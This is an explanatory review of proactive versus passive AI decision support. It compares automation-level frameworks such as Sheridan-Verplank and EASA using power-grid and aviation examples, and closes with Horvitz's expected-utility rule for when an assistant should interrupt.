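# Proactive and passive AI decision support and their effects on user trust and workload

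## What is the difference between passive and proactive assistance?

A decision-support system is software that gives an operator information, advice or prepared actions for a decision. The operator is the person who does the task and is responsible for the decision, such as an air traffic controller, pilot, clinician or programmer.

Passive assistance shows information, or answers when the operator consults it, and leaves the next step to the operator. Proactive assistance begins without a request, because the system anticipates a need or a next step. For example, a road map on a screen is passive, while a navigation system that suggests another route before a traffic jam forms is proactive.

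People often use "proactive" more loosely than that. Zargham, Ferguson and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Systems in HCI and AI*, complain that people apply the word to simple reminders as readily as to systems that work out a user's goals and act on them. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of the field, offer a stricter test. The system must introduce something that the user's request or a preset rule did not already settle, such as when to step in or a new goal, and it must have had the option of staying silent. A kitchen timer fails this test because its user chose in advance when it would sound. Strictly, so does an alarm that rings whenever the load on a power line passes a fixed limit. Software passes if it forecasts the line's load and decides whether to warn now or wait for a better forecast. *(Computer) Vision in Action* (2026) also counts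 initiative taken at any point in an exchange that is already under way, so proactive help does not have to start the conversation.

### Initiative, content and authority

People often use "proactive" without separating initiative, content and authority. Initiative is whether the user or the system starts an exchange or action. Content is what the user gets, which may be information, a recommendation or an action. Authority is the final say over whether an action happens. Assessment frameworks build formal scales from these distinctions, but a few familiar devices are enough to show that the three vary independently.

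| Example | Who starts | What the user gets | Who has the final say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm for an overloaded line | System | Information | Operator |
| Route planner that a driver opens | Driver | Recommendation | Driver |
| Autopilot that a pilot switches on | Pilot | Action | System, until the pilot disconnects it |
| Refund request that software drafts unasked | System | Prepared action | Customer |
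| Relay that cuts off a short-circuited line | System | Action | System |

Whether a system starts without being asked is separate from how much it does. An alarm goes off without a request but only gives information, while an autopilot does a great deal but only after someone switches it on. Tang and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that one system can give unrequested advice without ever acting, while another can carry out an explicit request from start to finish with no further human involvement.

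*LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes GridDebugAgent, a research system that works through a problem on its own after a user makes a request. The user gives it a scenario on a simulated power grid, such as the loss of a line. The agent looks up the state of the network, proposes a correction, executes it and recalculates the power flows. It repeats this loop until no violation remains or it reaches its limit of 50 rounds. In one run, the loss of a line pushed the voltage too high at two points, and the agent lowered the generator settings until the problem was gone.

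Tang and colleagues warn against ranking questions, suggestions and execution from least to most proactive, because each has its own drawbacks. Asking the user a question reduces the system's uncertainty, but answering it takes mental effort. A suggestion leaves the user in control but can influence their choice. Executing a task for the user saves them work but raises the problems of getting permission and undoing mistakes.

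### A line that will overload in twenty minutes

Power grids are a useful running example because their operators work under time pressure. Operators in control rooms keep the flow on each line below its limit; a line above 100 percent of its rated load is overloaded. Congestion can trigger cascading failures and cause a large blackout, according to Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*.

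Suppose it is 14:00 and a power line will exceed its limit at 14:20. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020), a paper from the French grid company RTE, lists the remedies. Operators can switch connections to reroute power, change what power plants produce, cut consumption by a few percent or draw on batteries. Switching works quickly, while starting a plant can take hours. So the operator probably needs to find a switching action soon, and how well that search goes depends a good deal on the assistant.

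The most passive assistant only shows the load on each power line. The operator must notice which line needs attention, predict how its load will change, think of a remedy and test it in a simulator. Marot and colleagues describe much of present practice this way, with information spread over dozens of screens and operators searching for solutions by hand, guided mainly by experience.

A second kind of assistant answers questions. The operator asks which lines will exceed their limits in the next half hour, or what would happen if a particular switch opened, and gets a forecast or even a full recommendation. However good the answer is, the assistance is still passive, and it helps only an operator who already suspects that something is wrong.

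An assistant that warns detects problems and alerts the operator without being asked. For example, at 14:00 it might report that a line will exceed its limit at 14:20. It only provides information, so the operator still has to work out what to do.

Some assistants also propose a remedy, such as a switching action together with its expected effect on neighboring lines. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) describes a demonstration in which the operator sees a ranked list of switching changes, tries candidates in a simulator and confirms one before it goes to the grid. GridOptions, which Leyli-abadi and colleagues call the first AI decision-support tool in a transmission operator's control room, looks up to 24 hours ahead and offers several different plans with the advantages and disadvantages of each. The operator compares these plans instead of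 accepting or rejecting a single answer, then carries out the chosen one.

Finally, an assistant can prepare the switching action and announce it. Two designs that give the operator very different authority can look almost the same on the screen. In one, the assistant waits for the operator's confirmation before acting. In the other, it displays "switching at 14:10 unless canceled", and the ten minutes until then are a veto window, the time in which a user can cancel an announced action. If the operator is on the phone about a different fault and doesn't respond, nothing happens in the first design, but the switches move in the second. Research systems also differ in whether they only advise or can act. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) contrasts GAIA, which only advises and leaves final decisions to human dispatchers, with Grid-Agent, which tries out a remedy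 in an isolated environment, validates it and can roll it back before accepting it.

Workload is the demand a task makes on a person relative to that person's capacity. When an assistant proposes a switching action, the operator no longer has to search for a remedy but does have to check the proposal, so the net effect on workload has to be measured. Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. An operator who traced an overload alone may have more of it than one who accepted a ready-made plan.

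Trust is the user's belief that the system will help in an uncertain situation. Reliance is the behavior of letting the system's output, or its lack of output, determine what one does. Reliance doesn't always reflect trust. An operator with two minutes left may accept a switching action despite doubting it. An operator who stops looking at the load display because no warning has come is relying on the assistant's silence. Operator control is both the power to direct, refuse, stop or reverse what the system does and the feeling of having that power. With a five-second veto window, the operator formally has this power but too little time to use it.

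### Why designers want anticipation, and why they fear it

The argument for proactive assistance begins with the fact that people can only ask about what they have noticed. OpenAI gave this reason when it introduced a version of ChatGPT that starts the conversation. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025), asking "always puts the burden on you for the next step".

The burden is heavier in control rooms and command posts. *Probabilistic Plan Recognition for Proactive Assistant Agents* (Oh, Meneguzzi and Sycara, 2014) argues for assistants that predict what users such as military planners and emergency responders will do next, because overload can badly damage the plans people make. Designers often also assume that people under load do not ask for help. This does not follow from the damage to their plans, but Marot and colleagues suggest how it could happen. Less experienced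 operators who concentrate hard on an unfamiliar situation have narrow attention, so they may miss important new information, such as a second overloaded power line, and therefore not ask about it.

Anticipating a problem also gives the user time to apply remedies that only work in advance, but the prediction may be wrong. Marot and colleagues give an example in which forecasts at 7:00 point to two possible incidents. One could occur around 9:00 and has three remedies that would still be available afterwards. The other could occur around 8:30 in a different area, and its single remedy works only in advance and must be decided on within a couple of minutes. A new simulation at 8:00 may show that the 9:00 problem has gone away. An assistant that presses for action on both at 7:00 could therefore cause needless switching, but if it waits for certainty, the only remedy for the 8:30 incident will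 no longer be available.

Besides the risk of bad forecasts, unrequested help interrupts users. *PROPER Agents* (2026) cites several user studies in which mistimed or misdirected help can undermine trust and the user's sense of agency. Marot and colleagues are more concerned that persuasive recommendations could lead control-room staff to rely on the system and gradually lose the expertise they would need when it fails.

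An assistant can also take over. Tang and colleagues therefore say software must verify permission and never infer it from behavior. Under this rule, an operator who has accepted ten switching proposals in a row has not authorized the eleventh. The rule seems right for a power grid, and it probably suits users elsewhere too. Zargham and colleagues report that people typically prefer to keep control, and favor a low level of proactivity at first that can rise as they get to know a system.

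One response to these opposing pressures is adaptive automation, in which the system varies how much it does as conditions change. *Digital Assistant in Aviation* (Causse, Imbert and colleagues, 2025) reviews an elaborate example called CODA, an experimental assistant for air traffic controllers. Sensors record the controller's brain activity, skin conductance and pulse. A decision tree combines estimates of the controller's mental state with current and predicted traffic, then selects no automation, partial delegation of tasks or full delegation. The system can then handle non-critical aircraft by itself while the controller attends to the rest.

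In adaptable automation, the user makes the change. The grid operator might set the assistant to "propose only" on a quiet morning and hand it routine switching during a storm. Adaptive automation saves a busy user from having to manage the assistant, but it can change the division of labor without being asked. Adaptable automation leaves that choice to the user, who then has to make it when they have the least attention to spare. The two approaches therefore differ in who takes the initiative to change the division of labor, not just in who initiates a single warning or action.

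### From cockpit assistants to always-on agents

Proactive assistance predates language models. In the 1990s, engineers built CASSY, an experimental cockpit assistant that inferred the pilot's intentions, compared the pilot's actions with what the situation required, and issued alerts or proposed corrections. Its military successor, CAMA, could also intervene to prevent hazardous maneuvers. COGPIT, a 2003 design, could temporarily take control if it assessed the pilot as disoriented enough. Causse and colleagues contrast such assistants with conventional automation like the autopilot, which executes predefined functions by fixed logic and takes little account of the pilot.

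*Having Lunch Now* (2025) traces a long debate over how much initiative users and systems should each take. Pattie Maes, a computer scientist, held that growing complexity made delegation inevitable and that software agents should take the initiative for overloaded users. James Allen, who worked on dialogue systems, described "mixed initiative", in which the user and the system take turns leading as the exchange requires. The best-known attempt at unrequested help in office software was Clippy, the animated paperclip in Microsoft Office, which Marot and colleagues cite as a bad design that disrupted and frustrated its users. Myers and Yorke-Smith later designed an office agent, described in *Proactive Behavior of a Personal Assistive Agent* (2007), with a separate layer of reasoning that identified potentially helpful actions and decided when it was appropriate to perform them.

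Language models greatly expanded what such agents could do. OpenAI's products of 2025 and 2026 separate initiative from content fairly clearly. The ChatGPT agent of July 2025 could operate websites and run code, but it worked from the user's instructions and, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent*, requested permission before consequential steps. Pulse, which followed in September 2025, took the initiative but delivered only information. It did research overnight that nobody had specifically requested and presented the results as cards in the morning.

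Dots, which OpenAI launched in September 2026, are agents that keep running in the background and can both start unasked and act. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a Dot detects that its user is working through dinner, checks the calendar and suggests two deliveries with prices. After the user picks one, the Dot prepares the order and waits for approval before placing it. The system takes the initiative, but the user keeps authority over what it does. Dots use read-only tools when they do research on their own, and users can set rules that block particular actions or require approval for them, which is a simple form of adaptable automation.

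Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that on December 2, 2026, OpenAI extended its Dots assistants from the $100-a-month plan to subscribers who pay $20. Meta's Muse is a rival assistant of the same kind. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a Dot that notices a price cut on a television its user bought weeks earlier, checks the store's policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. This sort of help is new to many people. In the *ProAgent* (2025) user study, 90 percent of the 20 participants had never used a proactive personal assistant.

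OpenAI discontinued Pulse and moved its daily updates into scheduled tasks, which users set up themselves. It explained on a help page, *ChatGPT Pulse*, that proactive features had been most useful when they were personal, geared to action and steerable by the user. A scheduled briefing is close to the line Tang and colleagues draw between passive and proactive assistance, because the user now sets the time but the software still selects the content.

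## How do assessment frameworks classify an assistant's initiative?

Most assessment frameworks still classify systems by how much of a job they automate, which was the main question for engineers who graded automation decades before companies sold proactive assistants. Few frameworks record whether anyone asked for the help. Two grid assistants can therefore receive the same classification even if one raises alarms unprompted and the other responds only when the operator asks.

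### Ten levels of automation

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at MIT, published the best-known scale in 1978 in a report on remotely operated undersea vehicles. Kirwan (2025), a human factors specialist at the air traffic organization Eurocontrol, lists its ten levels in *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*. In paraphrase, they are:

1. The computer gives no help, and the human decides and does everything.
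2. The computer lays out all the options.
3. It cuts the options down to a few.
4. It suggests one option.
5. It carries out its suggestion once the human approves.
6. It carries out its suggestion unless the human vetoes it within a limited time.
7. It acts, and always tells the human afterwards.
8. It acts, and tells the human only on request.
9. It acts, and tells the human only if it decides to.
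10. It decides and acts alone, and ignores the human.

The scale classifies designs by how much of the deciding and acting the computer does, and it separates similar designs well. For example, a grid assistant that waits for confirmation before switching is at level 5, while one that displays "switching at 14:10 unless canceled" is at level 6.

The levels-of-automation scale is much less useful for assistants that only provide information. It has no level between giving no help and laying out all the options, so a silent display of line loads and an alarm about a coming overload are both level 1. Level 4 covers a suggestion whether or not the operator asked for it.

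Only levels 7 to 9 of the scale depend on who starts an exchange, and they concern reports of actions the computer has already taken. At level 9 the computer decides whether to report an action, so the human may never hear about it. A higher level therefore doesn't mean that an assistant is more forthcoming. The scale also doesn't distinguish informing from anticipating, because a computer at any level may or may not anticipate problems.

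### Four stages, each with its own level

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens split the single scale into four, based on a simple model of how people process information. A machine can acquire information, analyze it, choose among alternatives and carry out the choice. Each stage has its own level of automation, from low to high. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) summarizes these stages in its 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*.

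On the power grid, meters that record the load on each line automate acquisition. Software that calculates an overload at 14:20 automates analysis. Choosing which connection to switch is decision-making, and operating the switch is implementation. An assistant that only warns is highly automated in analysis and not at all in implementation, a combination the 1978 scale did not represent well.

Forecasting also belongs to the analysis stage because it is a kind of inference. The stages distinguish predicting the future from registering the present, but they don't distinguish whether a system presents information unprompted or waits for the user to look. A forecast that stays on a screen until someone opens it and a forecast that triggers an alarm automate the same stage to the same degree.

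### EASA's levels

EASA based its classification on these four stages and added a criterion, authority, which it defines as the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval. Developers who want to use machine learning in aviation assign their system a level, and the level helps determine which EASA objectives they must meet.

- **1A:** The system gathers or analyzes information for the user.
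- **1B:** It supports the user's choice among options.
- **2A, "cooperation":** It decides or acts automatically within a division of tasks fixed in advance, and the user can check and override everything.
- **2B, "collaboration":** It makes some decisions in relative independence, and it and the user can redistribute tasks as they go.
- **3A:** It decides and acts, and the user steps in only after an alert, when safety requires it.
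- **3B:** It operates with no user involved.

In EASA's classification, the user has full authority through level 2A, partial authority at 2B and limited authority at 3A. At 2A, software might decide to continue an automatic landing while the pilot remains free to abandon it. In EASA's example of 2B, the software manages speed during a descent, using the throttle and airbrakes, while the pilot manages attitude and trim. AIN's *EASA addresses AI implementation updated concept paper* (2024) describes another 2B example from EASA's paper, a virtual copilot called Proxima. It would monitor the pilot's mental and physical state, workload and communications, and intervene where appropriate.

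EASA separates level 2B from 2A by three abilities: taking over some authority for decisions, sharing an understanding of the situation with the user, and reallocating tasks in real time. Proxima would start things unasked, but that is not why it is at 2B. EASA explicitly places prediction at 1A, the lowest level, so software that forecasts an overload and raises an alarm unasked is at the same level as software that sorts incoming messages.

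This is a reasonable choice for a safety regulator, because a wrong switching action can overload other lines, while a needless warning takes up some of an operator's attention. But as a result, the level gives very little indication of how often an assistant will interrupt, which is a large part of what its user will notice.

In his summary, Kirwan describes a 2B system as an autonomous agent that can take initiative, and he ties "proactiveness" to 2B and above. EASA's classification criteria, however, don't require initiative at 2B or exclude it at lower levels. Initiative may well be common at 2B, since it's hard to renegotiate tasks with a partner that never starts an exchange.

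EASA's AI levels are also static, whereas levels of automation, as EASA points out, can change during a flight or a shift. The developer must assign the highest level that applies to a system and, in case of doubt, the higher one. CODA, the air traffic assistant that switches between three modes as the controller's state and the traffic change, would keep the same EASA level in all three.

The boundary between Levels 1 and 2A is unclear. In EASA's overview, the user carries out every action at Level 1, but a later note allows automatic action at that level and treats it as irrelevant to the classification. Level 2A includes systems that automatically carry out what the user has decided. A grid assistant that operates the switches after the operator clicks "confirm" could arguably belong to either level, and the rule for doubtful cases puts it in 2A.

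In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI at Levels 1 and 2, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. A further proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to individual fields of aviation. In June 2026, the agency released a draft third issue of its concept paper. The draft adds guidance for Level 3, where the user may be remote or absent, and was open for comment until August 12 (EASA, 2026).

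*EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, also lists a Level 0 for software that gathers and analyzes information without direct interaction with an end user and without any link to decisions (EASA, 2026). This is the closest EASA comes to sorting systems by interaction, but Level 1 still includes both systems that respond when asked and systems that offer help unasked.

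### A scale that starts from who speaks first

In research on dialogue systems, Matthias Kraus and colleagues grade the proactive behavior of conversational assistants on four levels. At "none", the assistant responds only when the user addresses it. At "notification" it draws the user's attention unasked, at "suggestion" it proposes what to do, and at "intervention" it acts on the user's behalf.

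Assistance changes from passive to proactive between "none" and "notification". The assistant takes the initiative at every level above "none", so in the strict sense of initiative the scale has just two values, asked and unasked. Moving from notification to suggestion changes the content of the help, and moving from suggestion to intervention changes who has authority. Tang and colleagues warned against this kind of ranking.

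It also groups together behaviors that the 1978 scale separates. An assistant that allows ten minutes for a veto before acting, one that acts and then reports, and one that acts without reporting would all count as interventions. If users in an experiment trust an intervening assistant less than a suggesting one, they may object to losing the final say rather than to unrequested help. To test whether unrequested help itself affects trust, an experimenter would have to offer the same suggestion to one group on request and to another without a request.

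### One grid assistant under four schemes

The table applies each scheme's definitions to versions of the grid assistant. For the four stages, it gives the furthest stage the assistant automates.

| What the assistant does | Sheridan and Verplank | Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens | EASA | Kraus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shows current line loads | 1 | Acquisition | Unclassified without machine learning | None |
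| Forecasts the overload when asked | 1 | Analysis | 1A | None |
| Warns of the overload unasked | 1 | Analysis | 1A | Notification |
| Recommends a switching action when asked | 4 | Decision | 1B | None |
| Recommends the same action unasked | 4 | Decision | 1B | Suggestion |
| Prepares the action unasked and switches after confirmation | 5 | Implementation | 2A | Suggestion |
| Announces the action and switches unless canceled | 6 | Implementation | 2A | Intervention |
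| Switches at once and reports afterwards | 7 | Implementation | 2B or 3A, depending on the operator's power to intervene | Intervention |

Under the first three schemes, whether the operator requested a forecast or recommendation doesn't affect its class. Only the scale by Kraus and colleagues distinguishes requested from unrequested output.

Sheridan and Verplank, like Kraus and colleagues, assign different levels to systems that wait for confirmation and systems that act unless canceled, but under EASA's scheme they can both be 2A. A grid company that compared two products by EASA level alone couldn't tell which one acts when the operator doesn't respond.

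The frameworks divide authority into far more levels than initiative. Six of Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels concern whether the human approves, vetoes or is told about an action that the computer carries out. EASA distinguishes full, partial and limited user authority, plus the case with no user. One framework classifies initiative only as present or absent, and the others don't classify it separately. None of the frameworks grades how early an assistant speaks, how certain it must be before speaking, or whether the user chose the trigger in advance.

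A framework could treat initiative as a separate dimension from autonomy. HACO, a framework by Dubey and colleagues that Kirwan reviews, lists proactiveness as one of six qualities of human-AI teams, along with others such as predictability. It also proposes "sliding autonomy", in which either the human or the system sets how much the system does. This separates initiative from autonomy in principle, but a list of qualities doesn't provide a way to measure either.

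### How HAIKU turns a class into questions

Developers who have classified an assistant still have to find out whether people can work with it safely. HAIKU, a European research project with 15 partners, built prototype "Intelligent Assistants" for cockpits, control towers and airports. Its provisional validation framework placed each assistant on EASA's levels, according to *Human AI teaming Knowledge and Understanding for aviation safety*, a summary on CORDIS, the European Commission's research site. The developers also matched their requirements to the framework's eight aspects of human-AI teaming.

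Within the same project, Kirwan developed a much longer set of 165 requirements, 51 of which overlap with EASA's guidance. The set covers eight areas, from human-centered design to the readiness of the organization that will use the system. The largest area, "sense-making", has 44 requirements and includes shared situation awareness and explanations. Each requirement is a question that the design team answers with yes, no, not applicable or to be decided, and the team justifies its answer.

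Kirwan went through the questions with the teams behind three prototypes between December 2023 and January 2025, usually for a full day each. One prototype, FOCUS, helps a lone pilot after a sudden shock, such as a lightning strike. Such a shock can impair thinking for about 20 seconds. Sensors for breathing, heart rate and skin conductance detect that the pilot is startled. FOCUS then uses an eye tracker to compare where the pilot is looking with where the emergency procedure requires attention, and highlights the instrument the pilot has missed.

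COMBI helps a crew that can't land at its planned airport. It finds up to three alternative airports in under a minute, a task that can take a crew 12 to 15 minutes. The pilots can question its choices and change its priorities. Kirwan rates it 2A/2B.

The third prototype, the Intelligent Sequence Assistant (ISA), is the hardest to classify. It orders landings and takeoffs on a single runway. If an arriving aircraft is flying faster than expected, ISA may calculate that the gap for a waiting departure is too small and move the landing ahead of the takeoff. The tower controller sees the new order with one line of explanation. If the controller does nothing for a short time, ISA puts the change into effect.

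ISA produces a new sequence that no controller demanded but that the controller can reject. This is level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale and an intervention by the definitions of Kraus and colleagues. Kirwan rates ISA 2A, although he describes 2A systems as completing tasks "as demanded by the operator". The rating can fit EASA's wording, because the controller can reject any change and switch ISA off. But it means that ISA takes the initiative one level below the level at which Kirwan considers systems proactive. FOCUS shows this mismatch even more clearly, since it can start by itself but only directs the pilot's attention.

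Kirwan's main extract from the requirements lists 43 of the 165, and several of these bear directly on unrequested help:

- Can the AI detect poor decisions by the user and offer alternatives?
- If the AI controls the switching of tasks, can the human reject one?
- Does information arrive early enough for the human to weigh it before acting?
- Does the user learn when the situation behind an alert is over, or that the response to it isn't working?
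- Do users know which aspects of their speech, gestures or physiology the AI monitors?

These are good questions for a grid operator to ask too. The question about alerts is easy to overlook, but an operator who has switched a line at 14:10 needs to know whether the overload predicted for 14:20 is still coming. None of the 43 questions covers how many alerts turn out to be needless or how often the assistant interrupts other work.

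A review can still reveal such problems. The day spent reviewing FOCUS produced 27 issues for its designers to consider, including that its highlighting might interfere with other alerts in an emergency. Whether a team notices such a problem presumably depends on who takes part in the review.

The yes-or-no format has weaknesses. One item asks both whether users trust the AI without trusting it too much and whether they have had training in recognizing its malfunctions. The recorded answer is yes, although the pilots and controllers had no such training, according to the justification. It attributes their caution to knowing that the assistants were prototypes, which is weak evidence of how they would treat a certified product after a year of daily use. The evidence for the requirements themselves is that design teams found them useful and changed their designs, but Kirwan had no comparison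 group of teams that worked without them.

### Indicators and trade-offs

AI4REALNET, another European project, tests AI for power grids, railways and air traffic control. Its three levels are even coarser than EASA's: full human control, "co-learning" between human and AI, and full AI control. The grid assistant that announces a switching action and leaves time to cancel it fits neither full human nor full AI control, and it fits co-learning only if it and the operator also learn from each other.

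The project's evaluation plan is more detailed, with 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios, according to CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*. Simulated cyberattacks and failures test how well a system recovers. The evaluation also covers trust, usability and collaboration, and its protocols assess workload and user experience. Trust and workload are the obvious indicators for an assistant that offers information unasked. But to isolate the effect of its initiative, a tester would also have to run the same scenario with the same forecasts available only on request.

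The project's conceptual framework suits such a test quite well. Leyli-abadi and colleagues divide an assistant into eight functions, listing anticipating future events separately from selecting how the human and the AI interact. The same forecast of the 14:20 overload could therefore be used in a silent display, a warning or a proposal, and a tester could change how the assistant helps without changing the quality of its help.

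They also describe two kinds of support that the usual scales neglect. In "animation", the AI requires the human to reflect or contribute. In "mirroring", it shows operators patterns in their own behavior so that they notice their biases. An assistant that asks an operator to explain a choice starts an exchange but offers no forecast, option or action, so Sheridan and Verplank's scale has no obvious level for it.

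*Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* (Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij, 2026), from the Dutch aerospace center NLR, sets out ten performance areas. One is human factors, which includes trust, situation awareness and biased decisions. The others are safety, resilience, security, accountability, responsibility, liability, efficiency, and societal and environmental sustainability. Assessors rate the design as acceptable, tolerable or unacceptable in each area.

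The assessment runs in a cycle of seven steps. The assessors examine critical scenarios, rate each area and weigh the results together, taking account of uncertainty and trade-offs. The designers then either change the design and repeat the cycle or move on to a more mature version. For example, a grid assistant that warns early and often might be rated acceptable for safety but only tolerable for human factors, and the assessors would have to decide whether the warnings justified the extra interruptions.

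Stroeve and colleagues argue that safety depends on how an AI system interacts with people, procedures, other systems and the surrounding conditions, so it isn't a property of the system alone. This is a good reason not to stop at classifying an assistant, because a level assigned only to the software leaves out most of these interactions.

There is still little evidence for the framework. Its detailed demonstration uses ISA, the runway assistant from HAIKU, and Kirwan is a co-author, so it is hardly an independent check on his requirements. Stroeve and colleagues report that no AI system with a medium level of automation was yet in use in aviation operations, so they could produce only qualitative findings.

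These aviation frameworks also exclude generative AI and systems that keep adapting. Kirwan leaves out large language models, and EASA's 2024 guidance covers only models that stop learning before approval. An always-on assistant such as OpenAI's Dots, which can write to its user at any hour about almost anything, is therefore outside the frameworks' scope.

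## How does an assistant decide when to step in?

An assistant that offers help unasked has to guess what its user needs. A wrong guess can interrupt the user needlessly or leave them without help when they need it. Eric Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* set out a rule for weighing these two harms against each other.

Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, applied the rule in LookOut, an add-on to Outlook, the company's email and calendar program. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated from the text how likely the user was to want to make an appointment or see the calendar. Horvitz trained the estimator on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. Depending on the estimate, LookOut did nothing, asked the user a question, or filled in an appointment for the user to edit.

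### The expected-utility rule

The assistant can help or stay silent, and the user may or may not need the help, so there are four possible outcomes. Horvitz gives each one a utility, a number for how good it is for the user. Expected utility is the average of these numbers, weighted by how likely each outcome is. If p is the probability that the user needs help, then:

- Expected utility of helping = p × U(help, needed) + (1 − p) × U(help, not needed)
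- Expected utility of silence = p × U(silence, needed) + (1 − p) × U(silence, not needed)

The assistant should help when the first number is higher. Horvitz plots the two as straight lines and finds the threshold where they cross. The same threshold follows from two differences:

- B = U(help, needed) − U(silence, needed), the gain from needed help
- C = U(silence, not needed) − U(help, not needed), the cost of needless help

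Subtracting the expected utility of silence from that of helping leaves p × B − (1 − p) × C. This is positive, and the assistant should step in, when

p > C / (C + B)

Suppose unneeded help does 1 unit of harm and needed help brings 4 units of benefit. The threshold for stepping in is then 1 / (1 + 4), or a 0.2 probability that the user needs help. At exactly this probability, four out of five interventions will be unneeded on average, and their total harm will equal the benefit of the fifth. If the user is in the middle of another task and an unneeded interruption does three times as much harm, the threshold rises to 3 / (3 + 4), or about 0.43.

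Horvitz argues that the threshold should depend on the situation. An unwanted offer is more disruptive when the user is concentrating deeply on another task, and less disruptive on a larger screen, where a calendar window that pops up covers less of what the user is reading. A user in a hurry loses more when help doesn't come, which increases B and lowers the threshold.

These effects can cancel out, because people under pressure are often both absorbed and rushed. If C and B both triple, the threshold stays at 0.2. Knowing that a user is busy is therefore not enough to decide whether an assistant should speak more or less.

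In the power grid example, p is the chance that the line will overload at 14:20 and that the operator has missed the problem. Another easy mistake is to use the chance of an overload alone, even though an operator who has already seen the problem doesn't need a warning. If an overload has a 60 percent chance of happening, and there is an independent 50 percent chance that the operator has missed it, p is 0.3. With the numbers above, the assistant should warn the operator if they are free and stay silent if they are in the middle of a task.

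Any grid company would value preventing an overload (B) at more than four times the cost of a glance at a screen (C). If B is 99 times C, the threshold falls to 1 percent, and the assistant gives many needless warnings.

The rule can lead to bad decisions if its inputs are wrong. If the software estimates p at 0.3 but the true value is 0.1, an assistant with C = 1 and B = 4 will speak and lose half a unit on average. LookOut kept learning from whether its user opened the calendar after reading a message, which could correct such errors over time. Users could also change its default utilities or set the thresholds directly. Horvitz points out that a threshold chosen directly still implies utilities. For example, a designer who makes an assistant speak at 50 percent has judged, perhaps without noticing, that needed help does exactly as much good as needless help does harm.

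### Asking first, or waiting

LookOut could also ask before acting. A question usually bothers the user less than an unwanted action, but when the user wants the help, having to answer a question first is a little worse than getting the help right away. This creates two thresholds, one between silence and asking and one between asking and acting.

Take the user in mid-task again, for whom help gains 4 if needed and costs 3 if not. Suppose a question gains 3 if the user needs help, and costs 0.5 otherwise. The expected gains over silence are:

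- Acting: 4p − 3(1 − p) = 7p − 3
- Asking: 3p − 0.5(1 − p) = 3.5p − 0.5

Silence is best when p is below 0.14, asking when it is between 0.14 and 0.71, and acting when it is above 0.71. If the assistant could not ask, it would switch from silence to action at 0.43, so asking replaces silence between 0.14 and 0.43 and action between 0.43 and 0.71.

Asking the user first works only if the question interrupts them very little. Asking "Would you like to see a forecast for this line?" interrupts the operator about as much as the forecast would, so the assistant might as well show the forecast. Questions are more useful before actions that are hard to undo.

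An agent in a group conversation can ask for permission to speak without using words. *Jarvis* (2026) describes a speech agent that either spoke at once or first raised a virtual hand and waited for permission. On average, participants rated the agent 3.57 for "not intrusive" when it spoke at once and 4.70 when it raised its hand. However, they always used the raised-hand version second, so they may have rated it higher because they had grown used to the agent. They rated the two versions similarly on whether the agent chose an appropriate moment to speak.

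If the user ignored a question from LookOut's animated character, the character waited, apologized and disappeared. It waited longer when the estimated probability of need was higher. LookOut thus treated silence as a refusal, whereas a veto window treats it as consent and so needs a much higher p to be worthwhile.

Horvitz also recommends that software do less when its confidence is low. If LookOut couldn't determine the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week instead of guessing a day. This leaves p unchanged but reduces C, because users can easily correct a calendar page that is roughly right.

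The basic rule compares helping now with not helping at all, but an assistant can often wait and help later. Suppose a grid operator is on the phone for three minutes. A needed warning gains 4 during the call and 3.5 afterwards, while a needless one loses 3 during the call and 1 afterwards. If the probability p that the warning is needed is 0.6, the expected gain is 1.2 from warning now and 1.7 from warning after the call. The assistant should therefore wait, even though p is above the 0.43 threshold for speaking now. But if the problem can only be fixed before the call ends, a later warning gains nothing and the assistant should interrupt.

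LookOut used a simple version of this idea. Horvitz recorded how long several users read a message before they opened the scheduling tools. They spent more time on longer messages, though the increase leveled off, and LookOut timed its offers to match this pattern.

### What current systems estimate

*When Should the Agent Speak?*, Tao An's 2026 survey of always-on assistants such as smart glasses, organizes the field around the same rule: intervene only if the expected benefit is greater than the expected harm of interrupting. Current systems can infer a user's goal with high reported accuracy and carry out tasks with many steps, but they mostly lack a model of when to act unprompted.

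The survey describes two bodies of research that rarely cite each other. From 1999 to 2017, researchers rigorously analyzed the downsides of interrupting users, but their software could do little for users. The agents of 2024 to 2026 are capable, but their designers have rediscovered those downsides only in part. Some account for false alarms, while others account for mental load, breaches of social norms or computing time, and no work combines them.

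An assistant interrupts too often if it counts only part of the harm an interruption does. Suppose an interruption does 3 units of harm but the software counts only 1. With B = 4, it will offer help whenever p is above 0.2, although the threshold should be 0.43. At p = 0.3, each offer does 0.9 units of net harm on average.

Many recent agents use a gate, a component that chooses at each turn whether to speak or stay silent, according to *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026). Developers usually test gates on conversations that have one correct moment to speak and are often partly or wholly synthetic. A gate that outputs only "speak" or "silent" also hides how its designers balanced giving needed help against avoiding unnecessary interruptions.

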